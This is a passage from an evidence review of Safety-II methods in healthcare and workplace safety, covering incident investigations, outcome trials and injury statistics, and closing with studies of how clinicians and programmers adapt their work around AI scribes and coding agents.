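Leveson's order of preference for preventing wrong tube connections follows the same reasoning. Researchers in Hong Kong and Australia have instead used a US Department of Veterans Affairs scale that grades recommendations as strong, medium or weak. Revising an existing policy is medium on that scale but in the lowest class of the three-part hierarchy, so percentages from the two scales are not comparable.

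Both scales rank recommendations by type rather than by measured effect, yet good training may prevent more harm than a badly designed cabinet that staff prop open. The scales also fit Safety-II imperfectly, because the highest grades go to measures that leave staff the least to adjust. Hiring another nurse would give a ward more room to adapt, but it is only a medium recommendation on the American scale. Still, a supporter of Safety-II would probably have no higher opinion than Leveson of a reminder to follow the policy.

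### What root cause analyses usually recommend

In *Our first review*, Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020) graded all 760 recommendations from 214 root cause analyses in Hong Kong's public hospitals. On the American scale, 2 per cent were strong, 15 per cent medium and 82 per cent weak. Training and education made up 61 per cent.

In one of these cases, a patient received the wrong dose of the antibiotic gentamicin. The investigators listed unclear communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist as a root cause, but did not explain what had been unclear. They recommended sharing the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting. Investigators elsewhere often concluded that staff had violated a policy when they had simply forgotten a check. Kwok and colleagues point out that the hospital authority had last run central training in root cause analysis in 2009, so some of these problems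 may have arisen because investigators did not use the method properly.

A study in London suggests that better analysis would not be enough. Anderson and colleagues, who developed the CARE model, reread one trust's root cause reports on "never events", incidents such as surgery on the wrong part of the body that the NHS considers preventable because national safeguards exist. *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well* (Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anderson's team found 144 misalignments between demand and capacity, such as staff shortages. Just under half of these had no action attached. When a check had failed, investigators usually added items to a checklist instead of designing a better check, and when staff had not followed a policy, they seldom asked why.

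The best report scored just over half the available marks, partly because Anderson and colleagues used criteria from resilience engineering that the investigators had never set out to meet. A trust need not act on every weakness, but the missing actions are harder to excuse, because the reports already contained evidence of problems that nobody proposed to address.

### Learning Teams compared with root cause analysis

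Robbins and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Evaluation of Learning Teams Versus Root Cause Analysis for Incident Investigation* (2021). They compared 22 Learning Team investigations with 22 root cause analyses from the same large NHS hospital. In a Learning Team, the people who do the work explain it and propose changes. The researchers counted the actions in each investigation and sorted them by whether they were aimed at the system or at individuals.

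| | Learning Teams | Root cause analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations | 22 | 22 |
| Median number of actions | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Share of actions aimed at the system | 57% | 30% |

If the medians are typical, a Learning Team produced about four recommendations aimed at the system, and a root cause analysis produced about one. Each also produced two or three aimed at individuals. The Learning Teams therefore seem to have recommended more changes to the system while still recommending the usual reminders and retraining.

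The hospital chose Learning Teams for incidents that looked from the start like process problems, rather than assigning incidents to the two methods at random. Anyone who investigates a faulty process is likely to recommend changing it, so a root cause analysis of the same incidents might have done so too. Robbins and colleagues also interviewed four Learning Team facilitators, and suggest that the participants, the meeting culture and the way of investigating might explain the difference. These explanations are plausible, but facilitators are likely to think well of the method they use. The hospital could have separated the effect of the method from the choice of cases by picking the method at random whenever a process problem came up.

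### Seven reports before the change and seven after

*From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compares investigation reports from before and after one English mental health trust adopted the new framework in 2023. The study covers all seven full systems-based reports from the year beginning in January 2024 and seven root cause reports drawn at random from the 28 that the trust completed in the year beginning in January 2022.

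They first graded the reports on eight questions, giving 0 for little evidence, 1 for some and 2 for good evidence. The average for involving the people affected rose from 0.86 to 2, and the average for using a systems approach rose from 1.14 to 2. The average for whether recommendations addressed the system, rested on evidence and came from collaboration rose from 1.0 to 1.86. Scores for avoiding blame and for treating human error as a symptom also rose, but with seven reports in each group, those differences could be due to chance.

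Challinor and colleagues acknowledge that the grading tool was made for systems-based reports, so a root cause analysis loses marks for not being a systems analysis. The scores show that the trust's investigators were doing what the new policy asked of them, but they are poor evidence that one method is better. The improvement in involving families is more persuasive, because a good root cause analysis could have involved them too.

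The recommendations changed much less. The researchers extracted 57 solutions from the root cause reports and 135 from the systems-based ones, or about 8 and 19 per report, and ranked them by the three-part hierarchy. (Their figures for the systems-based reports add up to 136.)

| Class of control | Root cause reports | Systems-based reports |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination or substitution | 2 (4%) | 1 (1%) |
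| Design | 8 (14%) | 14 (10%) |
| Administrative | 47 (82%) | 121 (89%) |

The weakest class of solutions made up a slightly larger share after the change, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Seven systems-based reports contained 15 solutions from the two stronger classes, compared with 10 in the root cause reports, but they also contained many more weak ones.

The most common solution in both sets was to remind staff of a policy or standard. One systems-based report recommended that professionals "should demonstrate in-depth professional curiosity". The systems-based reports contained more organisational solutions, but these were often updates to policies and procedures. None of the seven proposed a change to staffing, budgets or the physical surroundings, while the root cause reports contained two of each, including lockers so that staff would not carry personal phones.

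The two sets of solutions would look much alike on the American scale too. That scale would count policy revisions, audits and changes to forms or software as medium. Sorting the published categories that way would put between two-fifths and just over half of each set in the medium class.

Both kinds of report often recommended sharing the findings, which achieves little by itself. One encouraging change is that 15 of 19 such recommendations in the systems-based reports led to a further review or action, compared with 2 of 9 in the root cause reports.

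The larger number of solutions may have little to do with the method. All seven systems-based investigations concerned homicides or non-accidental deaths, while the root cause reports also covered a medication error, an episode of aggression and a decline in a patient's physical health. Investigators with seven cases a year can also spend longer on each than investigators with 28. If the seven sampled root cause reports were typical, the trust's full investigations produced about 230 solutions in the earlier year, so the total fell by around two-fifths while the number per report more than doubled. The smaller total may well be an improvement if the trust acts on more of the solutions.

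### Systems language and systems practice

Investigators can adopt the vocabulary of systems thinking more easily than the practice. In *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (2025), Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues examined 300 investigations of serious incidents from 56 Australian health services. In almost every report, the investigators said they had taken a systems approach, but they used root cause analysis in 39 per cent of cases and a mapping method designed for systems analysis in 1 per cent. Of the contributing factors they identified, 47 per cent concerned the people involved, and 32 reports cited no other kind of factor. On the American scale, 6 per cent of the recommendations were strong, 51 per cent medium and 43 per cent weak.

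Bowditch and colleagues think part of the trouble is that investigators rely on interviews and documents and rarely watch the work. An investigator who reads the policy and asks who departed from it will tend to recommend a clearer policy or more training. Watching several shifts may reveal that nobody can follow the policy when two patients need attention at once. This supports the weaker of Hollnagel's conclusions, that people can't interpret a failure without knowing how the work normally goes. But none of these studies tested whether investigators who observe ordinary work write stronger recommendations.

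The Health Services Safety Investigations Body reported a similar gap in England in October 2025. Its report, *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*, draws on interviews with the body's own investigators and teachers. They said NHS staff welcomed the move away from blame, but described a "superficiality of application" in the use of SEIPS. Beginners tend to sort their findings into its six categories without working out how, for example, a staffing gap and a confusing screen made each other worse.

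Limited training is one obvious reason. By July 2025, 21,952 NHS staff had enrolled on HSSIB's introductory course and 6,598 had completed it. For most people in HSSIB's support sessions, the course was their only training in systems-based investigation, and its designers did not intend it to prepare people to use the tools unaided. The government provided no central funding for the change, and some staff trained in their own time. HSSIB has called for more practical training and has some interest in that recommendation because it teaches these courses, although it sells no alternative method.

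The latest evaluation, Health Innovation Network's *Piloting the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF) in General Practice (GP)* (2026), covers the second year of a pilot among family doctors. It is a formative evaluation, meant to improve the programme while it is running. The main national study began in May 2022 and was due to finish in summer 2025, and THIS Institute's *Evaluating the patient safety incident response framework* lists it as in progress. Its researchers are following the policy across the NHS and in depth at selected organisations, which should show whether the mental health trust was typical.

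### From a recommendation to less harm

All of these comparisons count or grade what investigators wrote, and none shows that fewer patients came to harm. A recommendation can reduce harm only if managers accept and fund it, staff carry it out, and it works. Kwok and colleagues did not check whether the Hong Kong hospitals had carried out their recommendations, and Bowditch and colleagues report little evidence that incident investigations of any kind reduce harm in health care.

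Money and authority may also limit what investigators recommend, whichever method they use. Some investigators doubt that their organisation would carry out their proposals, and managers with tight budgets struggle to endorse expensive ones. An investigator who expects a refusal may ask for a revised policy instead of another nurse. If that is common, teaching investigators a new method will improve their explanations much more than their recommendations, which is roughly what happened in the mental health trust.

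Each new policy, audit or training session on a long list of recommendations also takes time from staff, some of whom already work under more policies than anyone could read. Nineteen recommendations are better than eight only if the extra eleven do more good than the work they displace.

Researchers could follow each recommendation for a year or two, record whether the trust had carried it out, and count how often similar incidents recurred. They would need data from many trusts, because a trust that investigates seven deaths a year has far too few cases to show whether its new method is preventing deaths.

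## Trials and before-and-after studies of safety outcomes

To test whether Safety-II makes people safer, researchers have to change how a workplace learns and then count injuries, deaths or something closely tied to them, not just recommendations. Cooper complained in 2020 that no peer-reviewed study had shown New-View ideas reducing injuries. Some hospital studies, both before and since, have measured outcomes, and one large project in Australian supermarkets counted injuries to staff.

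### What hospital studies have measured

*Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well within healthcare* (2025) is the broadest review of the hospital studies. The reviewers searched eight databases in February 2023, screened 5,298 records and kept 22 articles, which describe 16 tools. Five present a tool without testing it. The other 17, nine of them from the United Kingdom, come from seven high-income countries. None of the 17 concerns primary care.

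Few of these studies measured what happened to patients. Most asked staff whether the tool was useful or good for morale, and staff usually said it was. In a French children's hospital, everyone who answered a questionnaire agreed that the tool had improved relations between professions, but none of the changes was statistically significant.

Learning from Excellence, which began in a children's intensive care unit in Birmingham, England, in 2014, is the most studied tool. Anyone who sees a colleague do something well can fill in a short form, and the colleague receives a copy. A small team then picks some of the reports and asks the people involved how to make such work happen more often. The tool only loosely fits Hollnagel's proposal, which concerns ordinary work, because routine tasks done correctly, such as a nurse giving the right drug, are unlikely to be reported.

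The reviewers found two studies that measured outcomes close to patients' health, one on antibiotics and one on cardiac arrests. They rated both as high quality, although neither had a proper control group.

### Praise for good prescribing

Jones, Isaac and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Positive Feedback on Antimicrobial Stewardship*, tried to cut antibiotic use in the 31-bed Birmingham unit. Doctors there have to treat suspected sepsis quickly, but unnecessary doses encourage resistant bacteria. Between July and December 2017, the project team checked a few beds each day. Anyone who had written a prescription to a "gold standard" or given a new antibiotic promptly received a report explaining what they had done and why it helped. The team produced 554 reports and held 76 short interviews, which also yielded ideas for improvement.

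The unit used 2.01 doses per bed-day, compared with 2.15 in the same months of 2016, a fall of 6.5 per cent. Its use of meropenem, a broad-spectrum antibiotic, fell by 17.6 per cent. Infections acquired in hospital did not change significantly, and the share of prescriptions that met the gold standard rose from 46 to 73 per cent.

A difference of 6.5 per cent between two half-years in one unit could easily have another cause. The patients may have differed in ways nobody measured, and NHS hospitals were already under a national requirement to use fewer antibiotics every year. The fall in meropenem is harder to dismiss, because the hospital was restricting a similar drug at the time, which should have increased meropenem use. Staff also reviewed antibiotics more often, although they received no reports about this. Jones and colleagues suggest that staff may have been more aware of the subject,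 or may have behaved differently because someone was checking.

The unit had been using Learning from Excellence for three years and was already producing 50 to 100 reports a month, so the study tested the effect of adding reports aimed at one target. Those reports praised people mainly for meeting a preset standard. Such praise may be a better way to improve prescribing than criticism, but a hospital fully committed to Safety-I could use it too. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether studying people's adjustments makes patients safer.

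### "Save of the Month"

The cardiac arrest study has a more striking result. Seven wards with the highest arrest rates in one Scottish health organisation took part in a joint project, and McGregor et al. (2017) describe one of them, an acute medical unit at Wishaw General Hospital. Its rate was 4.3 arrests per 1,000 deaths and live discharges between October 2014 and February 2016, and 1.1 per 1,000 over the rest of 2016. That is a fall of about three-quarters. (The 2025 review misprints the first rate as 4.3 per 100, which would make it a fall of 97 per cent.)

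The 2015 white paper inspired one part of the project, "Save of the Month". The team displayed the anonymous story of a patient whose care had gone very well, and staff discussed why it had gone well and how to make that happen more reliably. McGregor et al. collected no data on this part, but they say it led to some of their other changes.

Most of those changes standardised the work. Staff had been writing a patient's target oxygen level in any of four places, but the support workers who took the readings looked in only one, so the unit chose that one. It also set times for routine observations, put up boards showing when each patient's next set was due, and wrote a checklist for low oxygen. The main hypothesis was that standard processes would reduce unwanted variation. But the team watched how people worked before deciding what to standardise, so the project is a fair example of the combination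 that Hollnagel and colleagues recommend. It is poor evidence for the effect of learning from success alone, and McGregor et al. accept that nobody can tell which change mattered most.

Something else may also have lowered the rate. ihub's *Reducing cardiac arrests for people at risk of deterioration in hospital care* reports that arrests fell by 27 per cent across 16 Scottish hospitals between 2013 and 2019, too little to explain the unit's fall of three-quarters. The unit's share of its hospital's arrests dropped from 26 to 11 per cent, so its arrests fell by about two-thirds relative to the rest of the hospital.

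Two other explanations are harder to rule out. One is that doctors became more willing to agree with dying patients not to attempt resuscitation. The study counted an arrest only when staff attempted resuscitation and the resuscitation team attended, so more of these agreements would have lowered the rate without making any patient safer. McGregor et al. did not measure whether they became more common. The other explanation is chance, because wards chosen for their high rates tend to have lower rates the following year whatever anyone does. The other pilot wards did not improve in the same way, which is some evidence against this explanation. But if seven wards try something and one does very well, that ward's results are also the most likely to be published.

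Research on related programmes gives more reason for caution. In *Validity and effectiveness of paediatric early warning systems*, a review of ways to spot children who are getting worse in hospital, uncontrolled before-and-after studies found fewer arrests of certain kinds, but seven other studies, including a high-quality randomised trial, found no change. In *Long term effect of a medical emergency team on cardiac arrests*, a hospital's cardiac arrest rate fell from 4.06 to 2.45 per 1,000 admissions while it was teaching staff about a new emergency team that had not yet started work. The teaching may have helped, or the rate may have been unusually high at the start.

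Hospitals have also tried to reduce cardiac arrests by studying failures. *Reducing cardiac arrests in the acute admissions unit*, by Beckett, Inglis and colleagues, describes a project in Stirling that combined a structured response to deteriorating patients, better decisions about end-of-life care, and the analysis of adverse events. McGregor et al. list Stirling's health board among those that had reduced arrests. A fair test of "Save of the Month" would compare it with a monthly review of an arrest, with everything else the same.

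### Surveys of safety culture

Other researchers have measured safety culture, the shared habits and beliefs that affect, for instance, whether a nurse speaks up about a mistake. Safety culture is a less direct measure of harm than cardiac arrests, but every member of staff can answer a questionnaire about it, so a single unit can supply enough data to analyse.

Wahl, Stenmarker and Ros (2022), in *Experience of learning from everyday work in daily safety huddles*, followed a 16-bed neonatal unit in Jönköping, Sweden. In October 2018 the unit introduced the Green Line, a meeting of five to ten minutes in which staff answered questions such as "How have we succeeded today?" The unit worked closely with Hollnagel to develop the meetings, and he attended one. This was probably the Swedish pilot he meant when he told an interviewer in 2019 that the benefits would take more than two months to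 appear.

Staff completed a questionnaire at the start and three more times up to December 2020. Most comparisons showed no difference. One of the 11 statements, "I point out when I think something is about to go wrong", scored lower in the last survey than in the one before. With so many comparisons, this drop could be due to chance. Only 44 per cent of staff answered the last survey, which took place during the pandemic.

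The interviews are more informative than the surveys. Most staff liked the meetings but found it hard to describe things that had gone well, which is a practical problem for Safety-II. An observer may notice more of these things in an hour than staff can recall in ten minutes. The unit also cut the meetings from daily to twice a week and did not hold all of those, so the surveys measured the effects of a fairly weak intervention. The meetings still led to some practical improvements on the unit.

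Birkeli, Thomas and colleagues, some of whom worked on the 2025 review, later ran a better-controlled test, reported in *No effect of learning from excellence on patient safety culture* (2026). They studied a Norwegian recovery unit, where nurses look after patients who have just had surgery. The unit adopted Learning from Excellence in November 2022, and an intensive care unit in the same hospital that did not adopt it was the comparison. The researchers used the hospital's annual staff survey, with two rounds before the change and two after. Response rates were at least 75 per cent.

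Relative to the comparison unit, scores for work engagement, teamwork and working conditions rose slightly, and the score for safety climate fell slightly. None of the four differences was statistically significant. The study did not measure harm to patients.

The title claims a little too much, because the study could not have detected a moderate effect. The published figures for teamwork are compatible with anything from a 14 per cent fall in the odds of a positive answer to a doubling of those odds. That range is probably too narrow, because the standard errors are about what one would get by treating every answer as independent, although each nurse answered five questions about teamwork. Safety climate in the recovery unit also had little room to improve, since about nine in ten answers about it were positive before the programme began.

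Nurses in the same unit spoke well of the programme in interviews. *Implementing Learning from Excellence in a postanaesthesia care unit* describes how two reports about a successful meeting before the ward round helped make such meetings mandatory for the sickest patients. One nurse said staff had long wanted this. Some nurses who never received a report felt left out. After six months, the unit stopped reading reports aloud at the start of each shift.

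Staff often describe benefits that do not appear in quantitative measures. Birkeli and colleagues cite a review of similar programmes in which 12 of 14 outcomes assessed through interviews and similar methods were positive, while only 7 of 40 quantitative outcomes improved significantly. Staff may be polite about a programme their colleagues worked hard on. The questionnaires may also miss real benefits, and the Norwegian one had no question about learning from successful work.

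### Thirty supermarkets without the safety paperwork

Outside health care, the outcome studies mostly concern approaches related to Safety-II, such as Continental Airlines' training in managing errors. The 34 studies that Cantu and colleagues found examined attempts to make organisations highly reliable. The best-known experiment with Dekker's Safety Differently took place at Woolworths, an Australian supermarket chain whose injury figures had stopped improving and were starting to worsen. According to Oberg in *The Woolworths Project*, Dekker asked an audience of safety staff and managers why they should not do away with the rules and let people do their jobs, and a member of the company's safety team replied, "Why not?"

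Michelle Oberg, a doctoral student whom Dekker supervised at Griffith University, then led a 12-month project in 30 stores in south-east Queensland, starting in September 2015. She divided the stores into three groups of ten.

| Group | Safety rules not required by law | Extra support | Reported result for lost-time injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Kept | None | Comparison group |
| Local Ownership | Removed | None | None given |
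| Ownership and Engagement | Removed | Three workshops and a change management programme | Significant fall (p = 0.03, d = 0.86) |

The main thing the stores could drop was the "safety pack", a monthly bundle of checklists, team talks and legal requirements. Nineteen of the 20 stores that had the choice dropped its compliance paperwork. Store managers said they spent less time chasing signatures and more time talking to their staff about safety. In surveys, staff in those 20 stores rated their managers' leadership higher. But only staff in the workshop stores felt significantly more in control of safety, so removing the rules was not enough to produce that feeling.

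Oberg compared the year before the project with the year of the project and found a significant fall in lost-time injuries (those that keep someone off work) in the workshop stores. The fall was 0.86 standard deviations (d = 0.86), which is conventionally a large effect. She writes that the changes probably caused the fall, though the project cannot prove it.

Comparing the three groups could have answered the question Woolworths started with. The difference between Local Ownership and the control stores would show the effect of removing the rules, and the difference between Local Ownership and the workshop stores would show what the workshops add. But Oberg gives no injury result for Local Ownership. If injuries did not rise there, that would suggest the paperwork had been doing little good. Without that result, the fall in injuries in the workshop stores may be due to the workshops, to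 removing the rules, or to both. Oberg also does not say whether injuries fell relative to the control stores or only relative to the same stores' previous year.

The grouping of stores is a further weakness. Oberg calls the project a controlled trial but does not describe assigning stores at random, and they appear to be grouped by area. The control group includes Sunnybank, Sunnybank Hills, Calamvale and Calamvale North, which are close together, while the workshop group includes Browns Plains, Park Ridge and Jimboomba, which are further out of Brisbane. A change in one area that year, such as a new area manager, could have changed the injury figures for most of a group.

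Oberg considers whether the extra attention might have reduced injuries. She argues that all 30 stores took part in the same research, so attention should have had the same effect everywhere. But only the group that improved had three workshops over nine months. She also considers whether those stores had begun to report fewer of their injuries, and says the researchers did not notice this. Such a change would be hard to notice, and one complaint she collected, about losing bonus money over incidents, suggests that some managers had a financial reason to report fewer.

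Woolworths paid for Oberg's scholarship, and she wrote the report for the company. No peer-reviewed version of the injury results seems to have followed. The podcast Safety on Tap interviewed Oberg when her doctorate was almost complete, in *ep038 the evidence is in less safety probably is more safety*. The results are a good reason to run a larger trial, but they do not justify the episode's title.

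### How many injuries a trial needs

Much of this uncertainty arises because serious harm is rare. Suppose two groups of workers work the same number of hours, and a programme cuts injuries by a quarter in one of them. If the control group has N injuries, the other should have about 0.75N, a difference of 0.25N.

Injury counts also vary by chance. If injuries happen independently, the variance of each count is about equal to the count, so the variance of the difference is N + 0.75N = 1.75N. For an 80 per cent chance of a significant result at the usual 5 per cent level, the expected difference, 0.25N, must be about 2.8 times its standard deviation, √(1.75N). Solving for N gives 2.8² × 1.75 ÷ 0.25², or about 220 injuries in the control group.

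| True fall in injuries | Injuries needed in the control group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 47 |
| 25% | 220 |
| 10% | About 1,490 |

If two workers in a hundred have a lost-time injury each year, a trial that needs 220 injuries in its control group must follow 11,000 workers in each group for a year. Fatal airline accidents are far rarer. At the 2013 white paper's rate of 1.4 per ten million flights, the control group alone would need about 42 years of the world's air traffic at its 2012 level to reach 220 accidents.

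Oberg doesn't state how many injuries the supermarkets had, but she plots them on a chart whose scale runs from 0 to 3. If the scale shows injuries per store per year, ten stores had at most 30. With 30 injuries in the control group, a trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall only if the fall is about 60 per cent or more. To have the same chance of detecting a fall of a quarter, Woolworths would have needed more than 70 stores in each group, and more still if some stores are much more dangerous than others. When a trial this small finds a significant effect, it usually overestimates the effect's size, because only a large difference can reach significance.

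Serious injuries are rare on any one hospital ward, so if a ward adopts Safety-II and has as many as the year before, the result is almost no evidence of whether Safety-II works. Near misses are more common and could be counted instead, but a programme that encourages people to talk about their work may well increase the number they report.

A company with hundreds of similar sites could avoid most of these problems by introducing the programme at a few sites at a time, in random order, and comparing the sites that have started with those still waiting. Woolworths could have done this if it had extended the workshops to the rest of its stores.

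### What has prevented accidents at work

Other ways of preventing accidents have much more evidence behind them. In *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) reviewed 100 studies that had measured injuries or a relevant substitute for them. Sixteen were randomised trials, 30 were before-and-after studies with a control group, and 54 followed the same measure over time.

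Engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches, particularly when they worked without anyone at the workplace having to decide to use them. Programmes aimed at a group or a whole organisation did better than those aimed at individual behaviour. Efforts to improve the safety climate, such as coaching leaders to talk about safety, had modest effects over short periods. Dyreborg and colleagues found that training alone is not effective.

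These findings support Leveson's view that designers should remove hazards before anyone relies on staff to cope with them. They give little support to approaches that concentrate on changing workers' behaviour. The review did not test Safety-II, because its searches ended in July 2015 and Safety-II was not one of its categories. The closest category is probably safety climate.

Dyreborg and colleagues observe that the less effective behavioural programmes often tried to prevent every kind of injury with one general method, such as training, without addressing particular hazards. The excellence reports and daily huddles that hospitals have tried can have the same weakness. By contrast, the team at Wishaw first found that low oxygen was the problem staff missed most often, then aimed its changes at it.

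Safety-II's supporters can fairly say that critics hold it to a standard many rivals do not meet. In Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), a follow-up to Dyreborg's review, RAND Europe researchers examined 53 later reviews. They found that the underlying studies were often of poor quality, and that some measured outcomes such as safety knowledge without checking whether injuries fell. But engineering controls have passed tests that Safety-II has not yet undergone, and a manager who can fund only one of them should take that into account.

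The choice is not always necessary, because people who do the work often know which hazards need an engineering fix. One store in Oberg's project decided that its box cutters were badly made and dangerous, and was able to try different knives. At another store, a large milk delivery caused dangerous congestion, and people had been hurt. The manager asked head office to split the delivery in two, which would have reduced the danger at its source without asking anyone to be more careful. Head office refused because the order was 30 crates short of the minimum.

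## How people adjust their work around AI systems

People who work with an AI product often notice its faults before anyone else does. They can rarely redesign the product, so they change how they work. Some changes make up for the faults, such as correcting a draft or not using the software for certain cases. Others remove a safeguard, as when someone approves a request without reading it. Both kinds are part of work-as-done, the job as people actually carry it out. Researchers have studied these changes most closely among doctors and programmers.

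### Doctors who talk to the software

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The designers assume that the doctor will talk to the patient normally, then read, correct and sign the draft. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at a Californian university health system about how they used the scribe in practice. All but three had used it in more than 50 consultations, so the sample includes few people who had stopped using it.

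The drafts contained mistakes that a person in the room would be unlikely to make. The software attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient, and when a nurse came in, it picked up a conversation about another patient's chemotherapy. If a doctor said a diagnosis was possible, the draft might present it as definite.

Clinicians corrected these errors and also changed how they ran the consultation. When a patient pointed to a rash, the doctor would say aloud that it was on the right arm. Others narrated their examinations or repeated the plan at the end, problem by problem. Some used the scribe only for the sections of the note they trusted. Guo and colleagues warn that a doctor who uses more medical jargon to get a better note may confuse the patient.

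Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, also compared drafts with the finished versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians. Of 713 edited passages, 40 per cent involved tests or procedures, 27 per cent drugs and 26 per cent diagnoses. In one example, a clinician changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 milligrams. More than half of the clinicians in the interviews said they made statements less certain, but only 4 per cent of the edited passages were changed in this way, so interviews are a poor guide to how often people make each kind of edit. The researchers did not check whether the drafts or the edits were right.

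*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of the danger. In a two-month pilot at another Californian health system in 2024, 31 doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They found an error that could have caused serious harm in 19 of the rated drafts (5.3 per cent). One draft listed diabetes in a patient who did not have it, and another left out a CT scan the doctor had discussed. At that rate, about 400 drafts in the whole pilot would have contained a potentially serious error. The true number may be higher, because doctors could rate only the errors they noticed. The review *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* cites a study that found at least one error of any kind in 70 per cent of drafts, compared with about a third in the pilot.

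Doctors made no changes to 15 per cent of the notes for which editing data were available. Some may have signed without reading, but a doctor who read every word could also have left most drafts alone, since doctors found nothing wrong with 68 per cent of the drafts they rated. An edit doesn't prove that the doctor read the rest of the note either.

### Why repairs hide defects

*For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, cites evidence on speech recognition, an older technology. The rate of clinically significant errors in its notes fell from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent after people reviewed them. Someone who saw only the finished notes would underestimate the software's error rate by a factor of about eight.

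In that case, people had removed about 88 per cent of the errors. If they became busier and caught only 70 per cent, the error rate in the finished notes would rise to about 19 per cent, even though the software had not changed. A hospital might cause this itself by cutting checking time because the finished notes were so good.

Software companies can see only some of the repairs that people make to an AI system's work. In the pilot that Taylor and colleagues describe, the vendor calculated what share of each note doctors had kept. If a doctor corrects one wrong dose in a 300-word note, that share is still 99.7 per cent. If a doctor says "right arm" aloud so that the microphone picks it up, the draft comes out correct and the vendor has no correction to count. The vendor also gets no corrections to an unreliable section from a doctor who has stopped using it.

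Abandoned drafts are also hard to interpret. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of a network of emergency departments, clinicians started 17,780 recordings, but only 13,400 led to a signed AI note. Some of the others were probably false starts or interruptions, and some may have produced drafts so poor that the clinician started again by hand. The developer needs to tell these cases apart but can't do so from the counts.

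People who use an AI scribe make up for both its limits and its defects. A microphone cannot see a rash, so somebody has to say where it is. But if the scribe attributes a husband's transplant to his wife, that is a fault the developer should fix. The developer may never hear about it if doctors always catch the error.

### Programmers who stop watching

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and takes actions for a programmer, such as running commands or reading files. Its designers provide several safeguards. The programmer can watch a log of what the agent is doing, has to approve certain actions, and can review the code at the end.

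For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put more effort into preparation, for example by listing things the agent must never delete, agreeing a plan with it, and dividing the job into small pieces that they could test separately. These steps compensated for weaknesses they already knew about. One developer had learned that an agent left alone on a large project would make a technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one.

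Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the small tasks also made watching seem unnecessary, because each was simple and soon finished. If so, using small tasks was a sensible fix that led people to drop one of the safeguards.

Many developers also took shortcuts when they reviewed the results. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary. Some trusted the agent when they knew too little to judge its work. One read every line of a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, thought it looked fine, and released it. Others were stricter, including a developer who would not approve any line they did not understand.

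A passing test is weaker evidence if the agent wrote both the test and the code, because the agent may have misunderstood the task both times. Another developer felt safer when two different agents gave similar answers, but both agents could be making the same mistake.

Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts "necessary adaptations" rather than laziness. Nobody can read everything an agent produces. But the interviews do not show how often the shortcuts cause people to miss a serious fault, so they are not evidence that the adaptations are good enough.

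In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about approving an agent's actions (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). The most common safeguard, used by 63 per cent, was to require approval or a warning before risky actions. Yet 64 per cent often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without looking closely. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code and 67 per cent among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Careful code review cannot replace checking actions, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave nothing in the code for a reviewer to find. Only 20 per cent of the developers logged or audited what their agents did.

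Knowing the risks did not seem to make people more careful. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers whose software could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approval without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven kinds of action.

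People reported these habits themselves, and approving a familiar, harmless command without much scrutiny is reasonable. Wu and colleagues did not measure whether any of the approvals caused damage.

### What automation leaves for people

Long before coding agents existed, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator with the tasks the designer cannot think how to automate. The operator has to monitor the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced. Monitoring and taking over both require skill, which the operator now has fewer chances to practise. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her point that people who lack the skill to do the work would not know what to look for when monitoring it.

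The survey supports the part of her argument about leftover tasks. Eighty-three per cent of the developers said agents had reduced their workload, but 63 per cent found at least five of ten supervisory tasks very or extremely demanding. Half reported both. The hardest task was understanding and reviewing code they had not written. A developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed spent quite a while working out how to change a font size, because the agent had written the code.

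Evidence that people lose skill is more mixed. The best comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible polyps on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4 per cent after.

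*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so only the changes within each row of this table are comparable.

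| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

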